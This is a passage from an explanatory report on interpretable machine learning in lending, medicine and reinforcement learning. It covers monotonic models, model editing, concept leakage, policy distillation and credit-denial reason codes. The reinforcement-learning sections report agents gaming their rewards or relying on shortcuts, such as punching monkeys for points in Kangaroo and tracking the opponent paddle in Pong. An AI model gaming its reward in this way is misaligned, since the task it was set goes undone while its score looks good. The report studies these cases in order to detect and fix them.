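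### Monotonicity constraints

A *monotonicity constraint* prevents the score from moving in the wrong direction as a variable rises. A lender might require that another missed payment never lowers an applicant's predicted risk if all else stays the same. The 1980 scorecard would fail a similar requirement for length of residence, because it gave new arrivals 39 points and people with two years at their address only 27.

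After fitting an additive model, a developer can replace a curve with the closest one that never falls. The usual method, isotonic regression, merges neighbouring bands whose scores are in the wrong order. If a band of 100 people has a score of 0.5 and the next band of 300 people has 0.3, both get the weighted average, 0.35.

Tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, need the constraint during training. When the algorithm considers a split on missed payments, it rejects the split if the side with more missed payments would get the lower risk. Later splits can still break the constraint. Suppose the group with no missed payments gets a risk of 0.1 and the other group gets 0.3. A later split on income could raise the first group's low earners to 0.4 and lower the second group's to 0.25, so a low earner would look safer after missing a payment. To prevent this, common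 software takes the midpoint of the original values, 0.2, and keeps all later values for the first group at or below it and all later values for the second group at or above it. Each tree then obeys the constraint, and so does their sum.

In a neural network, developers can require all the weights on the paths from a constrained input to the output to be zero or positive, and use only activation functions that never decrease as their input rises. Raising the constrained input then cannot lower the output. If every activation function is the most common kind, which is flat and then rises in a straight line, such a network cannot learn effects that level off, so developers also include activation functions that do. Developers can instead add a penalty during training whenever the score moves the wrong way. This makes the model easier to fit, but the score may still move the wrong way for applicants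 unlike those in the training data.

A monotonic model isn't necessarily readable. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* counts monotonic boosted trees as interpretable, but argues that only advanced technical staff can understand their results, whereas business and legal staff could probably use a small optimal tree directly. The monotonicity constraint lets a lender promise that a missed payment never helps an applicant, but it doesn't show how much a missed payment hurts or how that depends on the rest of the application.

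### From readable to justified

The pneumonia model is the best-known case of people reading a model and rejecting part of it. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether learned models could identify low-risk pneumonia patients to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers judged them too dangerous to use because a rule-learning system trained on the same kind of records had found the pattern described earlier, in which patients with asthma were less likely to die.

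Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the system had learned their risk with that treatment. The project needed an estimate of their risk without it, which is much higher.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they had no way of finding out what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to recommend sending them home. So the researchers used logistic regression, where they could fix the asthma problem by changing one number.

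When Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later, their additive model learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and patients with a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Researchers on the earlier project had not noticed either of these patterns. Heart rate seemed to make no difference to risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute, but only because the records listed normal heart rates as zero, which left no patients in that range.

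Whether a pattern needs fixing depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out in a lecture that the unedited pneumonia model is fine for a health insurer, which wants to predict how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. Under that care, asthma patients do have a lower risk of dying.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool that lets experts edit a model's curves on screen, and worked with a doctor to edit the same model. They set the asthma effect to zero, which is safer than the original but probably still too low. The data can't supply the right value because most of the asthma patients in it had received intensive care. They also removed a drop in risk after the age of 100, where there were few patients. In the validation sample, this edit affected 28 people and added two false alarms. The tool also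 showed that the people affected were disproportionately women, because women live longer, so even a cautious medical edit can affect a protected group unevenly.

Experts often disagree about what counts as justified. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, to review a loan model that used the ratio of debt to income. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were slightly less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway. One said the lender would not want to punish people for having no debt, and the other expected variables such as the number of open accounts to capture inexperience. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

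Two participants said they have to remove counterintuitive patterns because of the notices lenders send to refused applicants. Regulation B requires lenders only to name the factor behind a refusal. But applicants phone to ask about it, and staff need an answer that makes sense. In practice, the duty to state reasons can therefore push lenders to justify them as well.

People also disagree about how to make the changes. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends training the most accurate additive model first and then having experts prune or extend it, even if that makes it less accurate. One of the data scientists preferred to retrain the model until it learned the expected patterns, because that seemed more objective than drawing them in. Another liked the editing tool but worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship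 they want". GAM Changer logs every edit and the reason for it, so an auditor can at least check them. Retraining until the curves look right takes just as much judgment and may leave less of a record.

### What correlated inputs hide

The curves of an additive model show exactly how it calculates its output. They may still mislead a reader about how each variable relates to the outcome, because the model can divide an effect among correlated variables in many ways.

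In the extreme case of correlated variables, a lender's data contain the same measure of debt twice, as x1 and x2, and each unit of debt should add 1 to the risk score. The formulas x1, 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 and 3x1 − 2x2 then give every applicant the same score. But a reviewer might well delete the −2x2 term as indefensible because it lowers the score as debt rises. That would leave 3x1, which triples the effect of debt. A monotonicity constraint on both variables would have ruled out 3x1 − 2x2, although it would still allow any nonnegative weights on x1 and x2 that add up to 1.

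Real variables are rarely identical, but a sum of curves for some variables can often approximate the curve for another. Statisticians call this *concurvity*. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give an example with artificial data in which the outcome depends directly on three variables. When they replaced one of the three with a variable that had helped to generate it, the typical prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who had only the second model would see a clear curve for a variable with no direct effect on the outcome.

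One remedy is to penalise correlation between a model's curves during training. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) tested this on additive models whose curves are small neural networks, using data in which the outcome depended on only one of two variables. When the two variables were identical, the ordinary models used both, while the penalised models used one or the other, with no tendency towards the right one. When the correlation was 0.9, the penalised models used the right one more often. The penalty makes the curves less correlated with little loss of accuracy, but the model can still rely on the wrong variable. Zhang and colleagues add that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other in more complicated ways. They prefer to let experts choose among several models that predict about equally well, which is easier with methods that return many good scorecards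 or trees.

Correlation also makes it hard to know whether an edit has worked. If the hospital had deleted asthma from its data and retrained the model, related variables such as wheezing could have picked up part of its effect. Setting the asthma curve to zero after training avoids this because the other curves don't change. But training may already have spread some of the effect across those curves, and a doctor could not tell from the flat asthma curve whether it had.

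## How are agents that act over many steps kept to readable rules?

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The aim is to find a policy (a way of choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over a whole episode, such as a game of Pong.

The tree and rule-list algorithms described earlier need labelled examples, such as past borrowers marked by whether they defaulted. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right action for each state, and one bad action can worsen the results of every later step. Developers therefore usually train a neural network first and use the actions it chooses as the labels.

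### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest way to copy a network is to record its actions in many states and fit a decision tree to the record. But the tree will make a few mistakes, and these can lead it into states that the network never visited and the record doesn't cover. To deal with this, an older algorithm called DAGGER runs the tree, checks what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, adds those examples to the data and fits a new tree.

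Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAGGER with an algorithm called VIPER, which concentrates on the states where a wrong action is costly. It uses the network's estimate of Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the network's policy afterwards. V(s) is the same quantity when the first action is also the network's choice. Each state gets the weight

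w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. In Pong, when the ball is moving away, V might be 10 and the worst action might still leave 9.9, which gives a weight of 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst action loses a point and leaves 9, so the weight is 1. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second state is ten times as likely to appear. It then fits a tree with the standard greedy algorithm, repeats the process and keeps the best tree.

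VIPER uses this weighting because the reward a tree loses relative to the network equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s, tree's action) over the steps of the tree's own games. A tree that often disagrees with the network when the choice of action matters little can therefore earn more reward than one that disagrees once at a critical moment. On Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAGGER's needed 7,967.

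Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. They trained a tree with 31 nodes to play a simplified Pong against a wall, and it played perfectly in tests. Using a theorem prover, they then found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They found the bad decision, added one node at the top of the tree, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

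*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's trees may still be too big for a person to read, even if a computer can verify them. Anyone can trace the path behind a single action, but nobody could work through a whole deep tree by hand. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a method that cuts such trees back in steps and tests each version, so a reader can see which branches affect performance. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly on the reward, much as developers train a network, instead of copying an existing policy.

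### Searching for a program

A tree usually compares one variable with a threshold at a time. A short program can also do arithmetic, for example to steer a car in proportion to its distance from the centre of the road. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a person supplies a sketch that restricts the form of the program, and an algorithm searches for a good program of that form.

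The search is difficult because a small change to a program can have a large and erratic effect on its performance. The algorithm therefore trains a network first, then repeatedly replaces the current program with a similar one whose actions are closer to the network's. Like DAGGER, it includes situations that the program itself gets into when comparing actions, since an unfinished program might steer into a wall that the network would never approach. In a car-racing simulator, the resulting programs drove more smoothly than the network and transferred better to new tracks. But they scored lower overall, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey.

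Language models have since made programs much easier to find. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, gave a language model a Python description of the states, actions and reward. The model wrote candidate policies as code, received a report on how the best one had performed, and revised it. The programs matched or beat the best standard reinforcement learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 they needed less than a tenth as much interaction with the environment. They did worse at controlling the individual joints of simulated robots. The comparison favours the language model, which could draw on its earlier training, while the other algorithms had none.

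Some of these programs, such as the rules for giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, are easy to read. Others contain a planning algorithm that works out a new route at every step. A reviewer can check that code but would have to run it to find out why it made a particular move.

### Forcing decisions through named concepts

People can understand a rule only if they understand its inputs. If the input is a video frame, a rule about the brightness of one pixel explains very little. A *concept bottleneck* splits the model into two parts. The first turns the raw input into named concepts, such as the distance between two objects, and the second makes the decision using only those concepts.

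*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to Atari games. Its successive concept bottleneck agents, or SCoBots, work in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second applies fixed formulas to calculate relations such as distance and speed. The third chooses an action. A small network learns this third stage, and VIPER then copies the network into a tree. Developers can remove any object or relation before training.

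In Pong, a player has to return the ball past an opponent's paddle. When the researchers read the tree of a SCoBot trained on the game, they found that it chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's programmers had made the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

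Delfosse and colleagues tested this by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Nobody had noticed the problem in the networks. Heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced their decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible, but the maps didn't show how the networks used those objects.

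The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and it ranges from −21 to 21. The new agents averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that could use the opponent, 16.4 for a deep network and 14.6 for a human player. The difference between the two kinds of SCoBot is well within the variation between runs, so leaving out the opponent did not hurt performance. The new agents could also play when the opponent was invisible. Removing the opponent worked because the agents still had the ball's position, which the opponent's paddle had stood in for.

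Some bad policies come from a fault in the reward, which deleting an input cannot fix. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys at the bottom earns more points, so SCoBots learned to punch monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by adding a reward for getting closer to the baby.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for shortcuts like these in many more games by making changes that should not make the games harder. When the Pong opponent froze after each of its shots, the scores of two standard types of network fell from 19 and 18 to −15. One network's average score in Kangaroo fell from 13,525 to zero when the monkeys and their coconuts were removed. Human players improved on 13 of the 15 altered games. SCoBots had the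 smallest overall drop of any agent, at 20 per cent, but still did badly on most gameplay changes. A readable policy can learn the same shortcuts as a network, so somebody still has to read it and recognise them.

### When a concept carries more than its name

The number that represents a concept can contain information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. Suppose a lender uses a neural network to read bank statements and rate "stable income" from 0 to 1, and a decision tree then uses the rating. A reviewer would probably treat 0.81 and 0.83 as the same. But if the network tends to give 0.81 to people from one neighbourhood and 0.83 to people from another, the tree could split at 0.82 and separate applicants by neighbourhood without mentioning it. Researchers call this *leakage*. The same could happen with ethnicity.

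Leakage mainly affects *soft* concepts, which are probabilities. *Hard* concepts are plain yes-or-no answers. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the outcome, c the hard concepts, ĉ the soft ones and H the remaining uncertainty. If every applicant counts as having a stable income and half of them default, the hard concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about each. If everyone rated below 0.82 defaults and everyone else repays, the soft rating leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

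The main evidence comes from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). One experiment used two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, to tell odd digits from even ones. Both answers are no for a 7 or an 8, so hard yes-or-no concepts cannot separate them. The soft values still helped because they also reflect how much each image resembles a 4 or a 5. This leakage occurred even with random concepts unrelated to the task, and it increased with their number.

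Leakage also undermines one of the main attractions of concept bottlenecks, that a person can correct a wrong concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that such corrections can make a leaky model less accurate. If a loan officer replaces 0.81 with 1, this removes the hidden information the model was using.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* considers training the concepts before the model sees the final task, adding unnamed values to absorb other useful information, and removing correlations between concepts. None of these prevents leakage completely. Passing on only yes-or-no answers removes the decimals, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage can remain. Ten such answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and a model could convey extra information through the answers it gets wrong.

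Stopping leakage can also make a model less accurate if the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Some developers try to recover the accuracy by representing each concept with several numbers instead of one, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to increase leakage.

Developers can at least test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests. The first shuffles the concepts so that they no longer mean anything. A model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent with ten classes. The second replaces the model's concept values with the true ones, which should not reduce its accuracy. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier design that passes on continuous values leaked strongly.

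The Pong agent's problem was different because a fixed formula calculated the distance between the paddles, so the number measured exactly that distance. It indicated the ball's height only because the opponent follows the ball, and the researchers could fix this by deleting the opponent. A lender whose income rating also carries information about neighbourhood cannot use the same fix, because there is no separate neighbourhood variable to delete. The SCoBot experiments also used near-perfect object positions from the game's memory, so they do not show how much a learned object detector might leak.

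### How readable policies compare with networks

On some tasks, a tree copied from a network keeps all or nearly all of the network's score:

| Task | Readable policy | Share of the network's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Tree with 3 nodes | 100% | Bastani and colleagues |
| Pong | Tree with 769 nodes | 100% | Bastani and colleagues |
| Making a simulated two-legged robot run | Tree with 9,757 nodes | 96% | Bastani and colleagues |

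*ReShap* (2026) reports much wider variation in newer tests. On the Atari game RoadRunner, trees reached 99 and 103 per cent of two networks' scores. On LunarLander, trees reached between 46 and 82 per cent, depending on the network. A logistic regression reached 99 per cent of one LunarLander network's score and scored almost twice as much as another, so these percentages also depend on how good the original network was.

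In the largest comparison, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) copied networks into about 40,000 smaller policies. They rewrote the policies as plain step-by-step Python and used the time needed to compute one action and the length of the code as proxies for readability. A deep tree computes an action quickly because each decision follows only one path, but its code can be longer than a small network's.

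The copies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. No type of policy was best on every task. A tree best balanced score and readability on Pong, and a small network did on LunarLander. The least readable copies failed to solve Pong, perhaps because simpler policies generalise better. The number of inputs mattered a great deal. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180.

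SCoBots, which use concept bottlenecks, also did about as well as deep networks or better on nine Atari games, but both were trained for only 20 million frames. In Kangaroo, SCoBots with the extra reward averaged 4,050 points. The network that scored 13,525 in the tests by Blüml and colleagues had trained for ten times as long, although an agent can score highly in that game without rescuing the baby.

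*Prism* (2026) reports that adding a bottleneck to an agent that plays Go did not measurably weaken it. The agent won every game against GnuGo, an established Go program. One concept, labelled C16, was active in about 15 per cent of positions. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves in those positions with random ones, its win rate fell to 51.8 per cent. This shows that the agent depends on the concept, but nobody can give C16 as a reason for a move until someone works out what those positions have in common.

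## How is one decision turned into a stated reason, and is the reason accurate?

A lender that can read every part of its model still has to choose a few reasons to give when it refuses someone credit. The model may use hundreds of variables, while American denial notices usually list no more than four reasons.

### From points to reason codes

Lenders usually find the reasons by comparing the applicant with a reference, such as the average applicant. In the invented scorecard below, more points mean lower risk, and applicants need 60 points to get the loan.

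| | Payment history | Share of credit used | Length of employment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 25 | 18 | 83 |
| Average of those who just passed | 26 | 17 | 18 | 61 |
| Maximum | 45 | 50 | 20 | 115 |

Compared with all applicants, this one is 20 points behind on payment history, 10 on share of credit used and 8 on length of employment. If the lender reports the two largest shortfalls, her notice will list payment history and share of credit used. Compared with people who only just passed, she is behind by 6, 2 and 8 points, so the notice will list length of employment first and payment history second. Many of these people have missed payments too, so her payment record stands out less.

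The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, allows a lender to use either average, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore lawfully give the same person different main reasons.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that it is common to compare applicants with the maximum or something close to it. Here that would rank share of credit used first, with a shortfall of 35 points, mainly because the scorecard offers the most points for it. Nair and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, think the median is arguably more reasonable.

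The same subtraction works for any additive model. If f is the curve for one variable, that variable's contribution is f(applicant's value) − f(reference value), whatever values the other variables take.

The lender then has to put the variables into words. Many lenders group related variables, so that payments 30, 60 and 90 days late all appear as "delinquency". According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), they do this partly to make notices easier to understand and partly to protect information about their models.

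### Dividing up an interaction

Simple subtraction doesn't work when the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose a model predicts these default risks:

| | Low credit use | High credit use |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 5% | 8% |
| Missed payment | 10% | 25% |

An applicant with a missed payment and high credit use has a risk 20 percentage points higher than the reference, which has neither. If we start from the reference and add the missed payment first, the risk rises by 5 points, and adding high credit use then raises it by 15. In the opposite order, high credit use adds 3 points and the missed payment adds 17.

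The *Shapley value* of a variable is its average contribution over all possible orders. The missed payment gets (5 + 17) / 2 = 11 points and high credit use gets (15 + 3) / 2 = 9, which together make up the gap of 20. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. For variable k in a model with K variables, the formula is

φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ].

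The sum runs over every set S of the other variables, and |S| is the number of variables in S. In the version that Nair and colleagues recommend for credit refusals, v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before k. With two variables, the fraction is always one half.

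An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of applicant and reference values. Three variables have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so software usually approximates the result. The most popular software, *SHAP*, also replaces the single reference with an average over many records.

*LIME*, another common tool, generates records similar to the applicant's, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the closest records the most weight. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Nair and colleagues object that LIME cannot explain a refusal if the nearest approved applicants are far from the refused one and the model isn't close to linear in between.

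A reason code can name two variables but usually leaves out how they interact. FinRegLab imagines a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage balance is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. Naming the combination would be more precise, but applicants might conclude that they should pay down the mortgage even if that meant falling behind on other loans.

### Correlated inputs

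Shapley values become harder to interpret when several variables measure the same thing. Suppose the data in the example above record the missed payment twice, and the software fills in an absent copy from the one it already has. Whichever copy comes first gets all the points for the missed payment, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over all orders, each copy gets 4.5 points and high credit use gets 11. High credit use is now the leading reason, although the predictions have not changed.

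The two copies together receive 9 points, whereas the missed payment received 11 as a single variable. Lenders therefore can't reliably correct for duplication by adding up the points the software assigns to each copy.

The software could instead take the absent copy's value from the reference. But the model would then be run on a record in which one variable shows a missed payment and the other doesn't. No real person could have that record, so the model's output for it may mean very little.

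In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) avoid some of these problems by grouping variables before the calculation. They treat a card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use as one block, because any two determine the third, and always replace all three together. The lender still can't tell from the result whether a high balance or a low limit was responsible.

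### How much the reference matters in a complex model

Sudjianto and Burakov also measured how often the choice of reference changes the main reason. They simulated credit records, trained boosted trees on them and set a cut-off to refuse the riskiest 20 per cent. In each of five runs, they took 400 refused applicants and compared each one with 50 people who had just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant.

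Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. Replacing the model with the true risk formula, which the researchers knew because they had written the simulation, changed the leading reason for only about 7 per cent.

One applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of a credit limit of about $31,000. The randomly chosen references also used 53 per cent of their limits on average, but only about half had any late payments, so delinquency was the leading reason. The similar references had all paid late at some point, but used only 27 per cent of their limits, so credit use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. They regard the choice between the two groups as a policy decision that cannot be settled mathematically.

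With the random references, the applicant's second-largest reason was the length of their credit history, although their oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had built a pattern into the simulation that made heavy credit users safer if their credit histories were short, so the reason accurately reflected the model. But lenders don't have to state how a factor affected the decision, and an applicant who read only "length of credit history" would probably assume that theirs was too short.

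A variable's contribution to the score can also differ from what it indicates about the applicant's real risk. Among refused applicants in the simulation, credit card balances and limits accounted for an average of 0.42 of the gap in log odds. Once the rest of the file was known, also knowing the balances and limits raised the true log odds of default by only 0.19 on average. The two figures use different comparisons, but late payments and recent credit applications can already indicate much of the same financial stress.

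### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change that would have altered the outcome. To find one, software searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would lead the model to approve the loan. The EU Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation in the Austrian phone contract case.

The applicant with 45 points on the scorecard needed 15 more. Length of employment was the leading reason for her denial when the lender compared her with people who just passed, but even the maximum points for employment would have raised her score only to 55. A better payment history could have been enough, but she can't undo a missed payment. Using less of her available credit could also earn the 15 points, and she may be able to do that within months, yet this factor ranked last in the comparison.

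A reason can be faithful to the model, naming a factor that lowered the score, without being useful to the applicant. US law requires lenders to describe the decision accurately, but not to advise applicants on how to get a different one.

Nair and colleagues see practical difficulties with counterfactuals. The boundary between approval and refusal is an estimate, so an applicant who makes exactly the suggested change might still be refused under a slightly different model. Each applicant also has a different reference point, which a lender may find hard to explain to several customers. And the nearest approved point may require changes the applicant cannot make, although software can restrict the search to variables people can control.

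### Testing explanation tools on credit models

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, to test explanation tools on American credit bureau records (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). They used just over 600,000 records of credit card applicants, half for training and half for testing. They built a logistic regression and a small neural network with 44 variables each, and boosted trees and a larger neural network with 652 each.

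The researchers then selected 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10 per cent, their cut-off for refusal. They used nine tools to identify the four variables most responsible for each refusal. Five were commercial products, and the researchers set up the other four from open-source code. Six used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools selected the variables that raised the applicant's predicted risk most. The other two SHAP tools selected the variables with the largest effects in either direction, so they could include a variable that had lowered the applicant's predicted risk.

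Nobody knows the true main reasons for a complex model's decisions, so Blattner and Spiess tested *fidelity* indirectly. Fidelity here means whether the named variables mattered to the model. First, they looked for another applicant with similar values on the four named variables and checked whether the model would approve that person. If the four variables were decisive, the model should usually reject that person. Second, they changed the four variables in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four variables chosen at random.

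| Model | How the four variables were chosen | Similar applicants approved | Change in predicted risk | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models | SHAP, harmful effects only | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex models | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex models | At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP, harmful effects only | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
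| Logistic regression | At random | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was only slightly better than chance. It did much better on the logistic regression, where it also beat SHAP when the researchers changed the variables, perhaps because LIME's linear formula suits that kind of model. How a lender uses a tool also matters. With one of the SHAP tools that ignored the direction of effects, the complex models approved 24 per cent of the similar applicants.

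The SHAP tools that counted only harmful effects also passed a harder test, in which changing the variables they named always lowered the risk more than changing the four variables most closely correlated with them. But changing the variables named by even the best tool reversed only 15 per cent of the complex models' refusals. Some of the refused applicants were far above the cut-off, and each of several hundred variables has only a small effect. Four accurate reasons may therefore explain only a small part of such a refusal.

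These results cover only the choice of variables. The researchers could not test how well lenders translate variables into the reason codes that applicants read, because the credit bureau required them to hide some variable names from the companies. The results also may not apply to lenders that do not want an accurate answer. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same project, cites research showing that developers can make some post-hoc explanations misrepresent a model.

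### Agreement between tools

The study measured *consistency*, or how often tools named the same variables for the same refusal. Two SHAP tools that counted only harmful effects agreed on an average of 2.4 out of four variables for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. The corresponding averages for pairs of LIME tools were 1.1 and 0.3.

FinRegLab reports that consistency for complex models improved substantially after the researchers grouped related variables, but the size of the improvement depends on how broad the groups are. With 14 categories, such as loan balance and credit limit, agreement between the better SHAP tools on the complex models rose only from 1.8 to about 2.3. With four categories based on the type of loan, it reached 3.1, but an applicant would learn very little from a reason as broad as "credit card".

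The reasons also depend on which model the lender uses. When Blattner and Spiess applied the same SHAP tools to the boosted trees and the larger neural network, only 30 per cent of the named variables matched. Both explanations could still be accurate, because two models can reach similar predictions through different patterns.

### Advice that applicants could follow

To test *usability*, the researchers asked companies to find changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. They told the companies which variables could change in that time and by how much they usually changed. If applicants had made all the suggested changes, the logistic regression would have approved 80 per cent of them on average across the tools, the boosted trees 36 per cent and the larger neural network 27 per cent.

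The most successful advice was rarely practical. One tool could get 98 per cent of applicants past the boosted trees, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person. In another result, all applicants got past the logistic regression with only four changes each, but about half of those changes were outside the range the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

Even a realistic suggestion can have side effects that the calculation leaves out. Blattner and Spiess give the example of someone who is advised to reduce their card balances and does so by taking out a personal loan. The model might count the new loan against them, which would cancel much of the benefit. Predicting the result would require information about how people respond to advice, which a model of default does not contain.

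For about a third of applicants, none of the variables the companies gave as reasons for the refusal were among those they suggested changing. A lender that wanted both to explain its decisions and to help people get approved would often have to give them two different lists.

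## What does the explainability constraint cost, and who bears the cost?

Rudin argues that requiring a readable model often does not reduce accuracy. The claim is mainly about tabular data, in which every column already has a meaning, such as income or number of missed payments. Rudin's best-known example is the short Florida rule list that matched the accuracy of COMPAS.

If Rudin is right, lenders that use complex models give up readability for very little gain in accuracy. If not, requiring readable models makes lending decisions less accurate. Lenders may then lose money on bad loans, or applicants who would have repaid may be turned down because they have no way to show it.

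### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin's argument depends on how many models fit the same data about equally well. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f that satisfies

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where L is the error, f* is the best model and ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large, Rudin expects at least one of its members to be readable. For example, if only one in a million of the 26 billion ten-variable scorecards counted earlier fell within the tolerance, a lender would still have 26,000 to choose from.

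Large Rashomon sets are plausible in lending because repayment depends partly on things that no credit file records, such as a future illness. This limits how accurate any model can be, and many different models may come close to that limit. A good readable model is therefore likely but not guaranteed, so a lender has to build one and compare it with more complex models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring what each increase in complexity adds. It cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive power of much more complex ones.

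Rudin adds that readable models help developers find mistakes in their data, such as the miscoded heart rates in the pneumonia records. Correcting such mistakes can improve the next version of the model, so a comparison that uses the same data throughout may understate what a readable model can achieve.

A medical comparison, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), supports Rudin. An explainable boosting machine, the additive model described earlier, scored 0.843, while two kinds of boosted trees, a neural network and a large pretrained model scored between 0.843 and 0.844. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, and the pretrained model took about 19 minutes.

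Models with equal accuracy can still make different predictions about the same person. In the same study, the boosted trees' predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with the additive model's, but the pretrained models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.83. In principle, two models that each misclassify 20 per cent of applicants could classify as many as 40 per cent of them differently. Switching to a readable model may therefore change which people a lender refuses, even if average accuracy stays the same.

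### Benchmarks with pretrained models

Pretrained tabular models now lead the main benchmarks. Developers train them on many tables, often artificial ones. A lender then gives the model past borrowers' records and outcomes along with each new application, and the model predicts the applicant's outcome without further training.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 data sets. Some of the data sets test predictions on later periods, which matters for lenders because borrowers and economic conditions change.

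| Method | Rating: predicting categories | Rating: predicting numbers | Best method's error was lower by (categories) | Best method's error was lower by (numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the leading pretrained model | 1,405 | 1,498 | 10% | 4% |
| CatBoost, tuned boosted trees | 1,169 | 1,182 | 21% | 9% |
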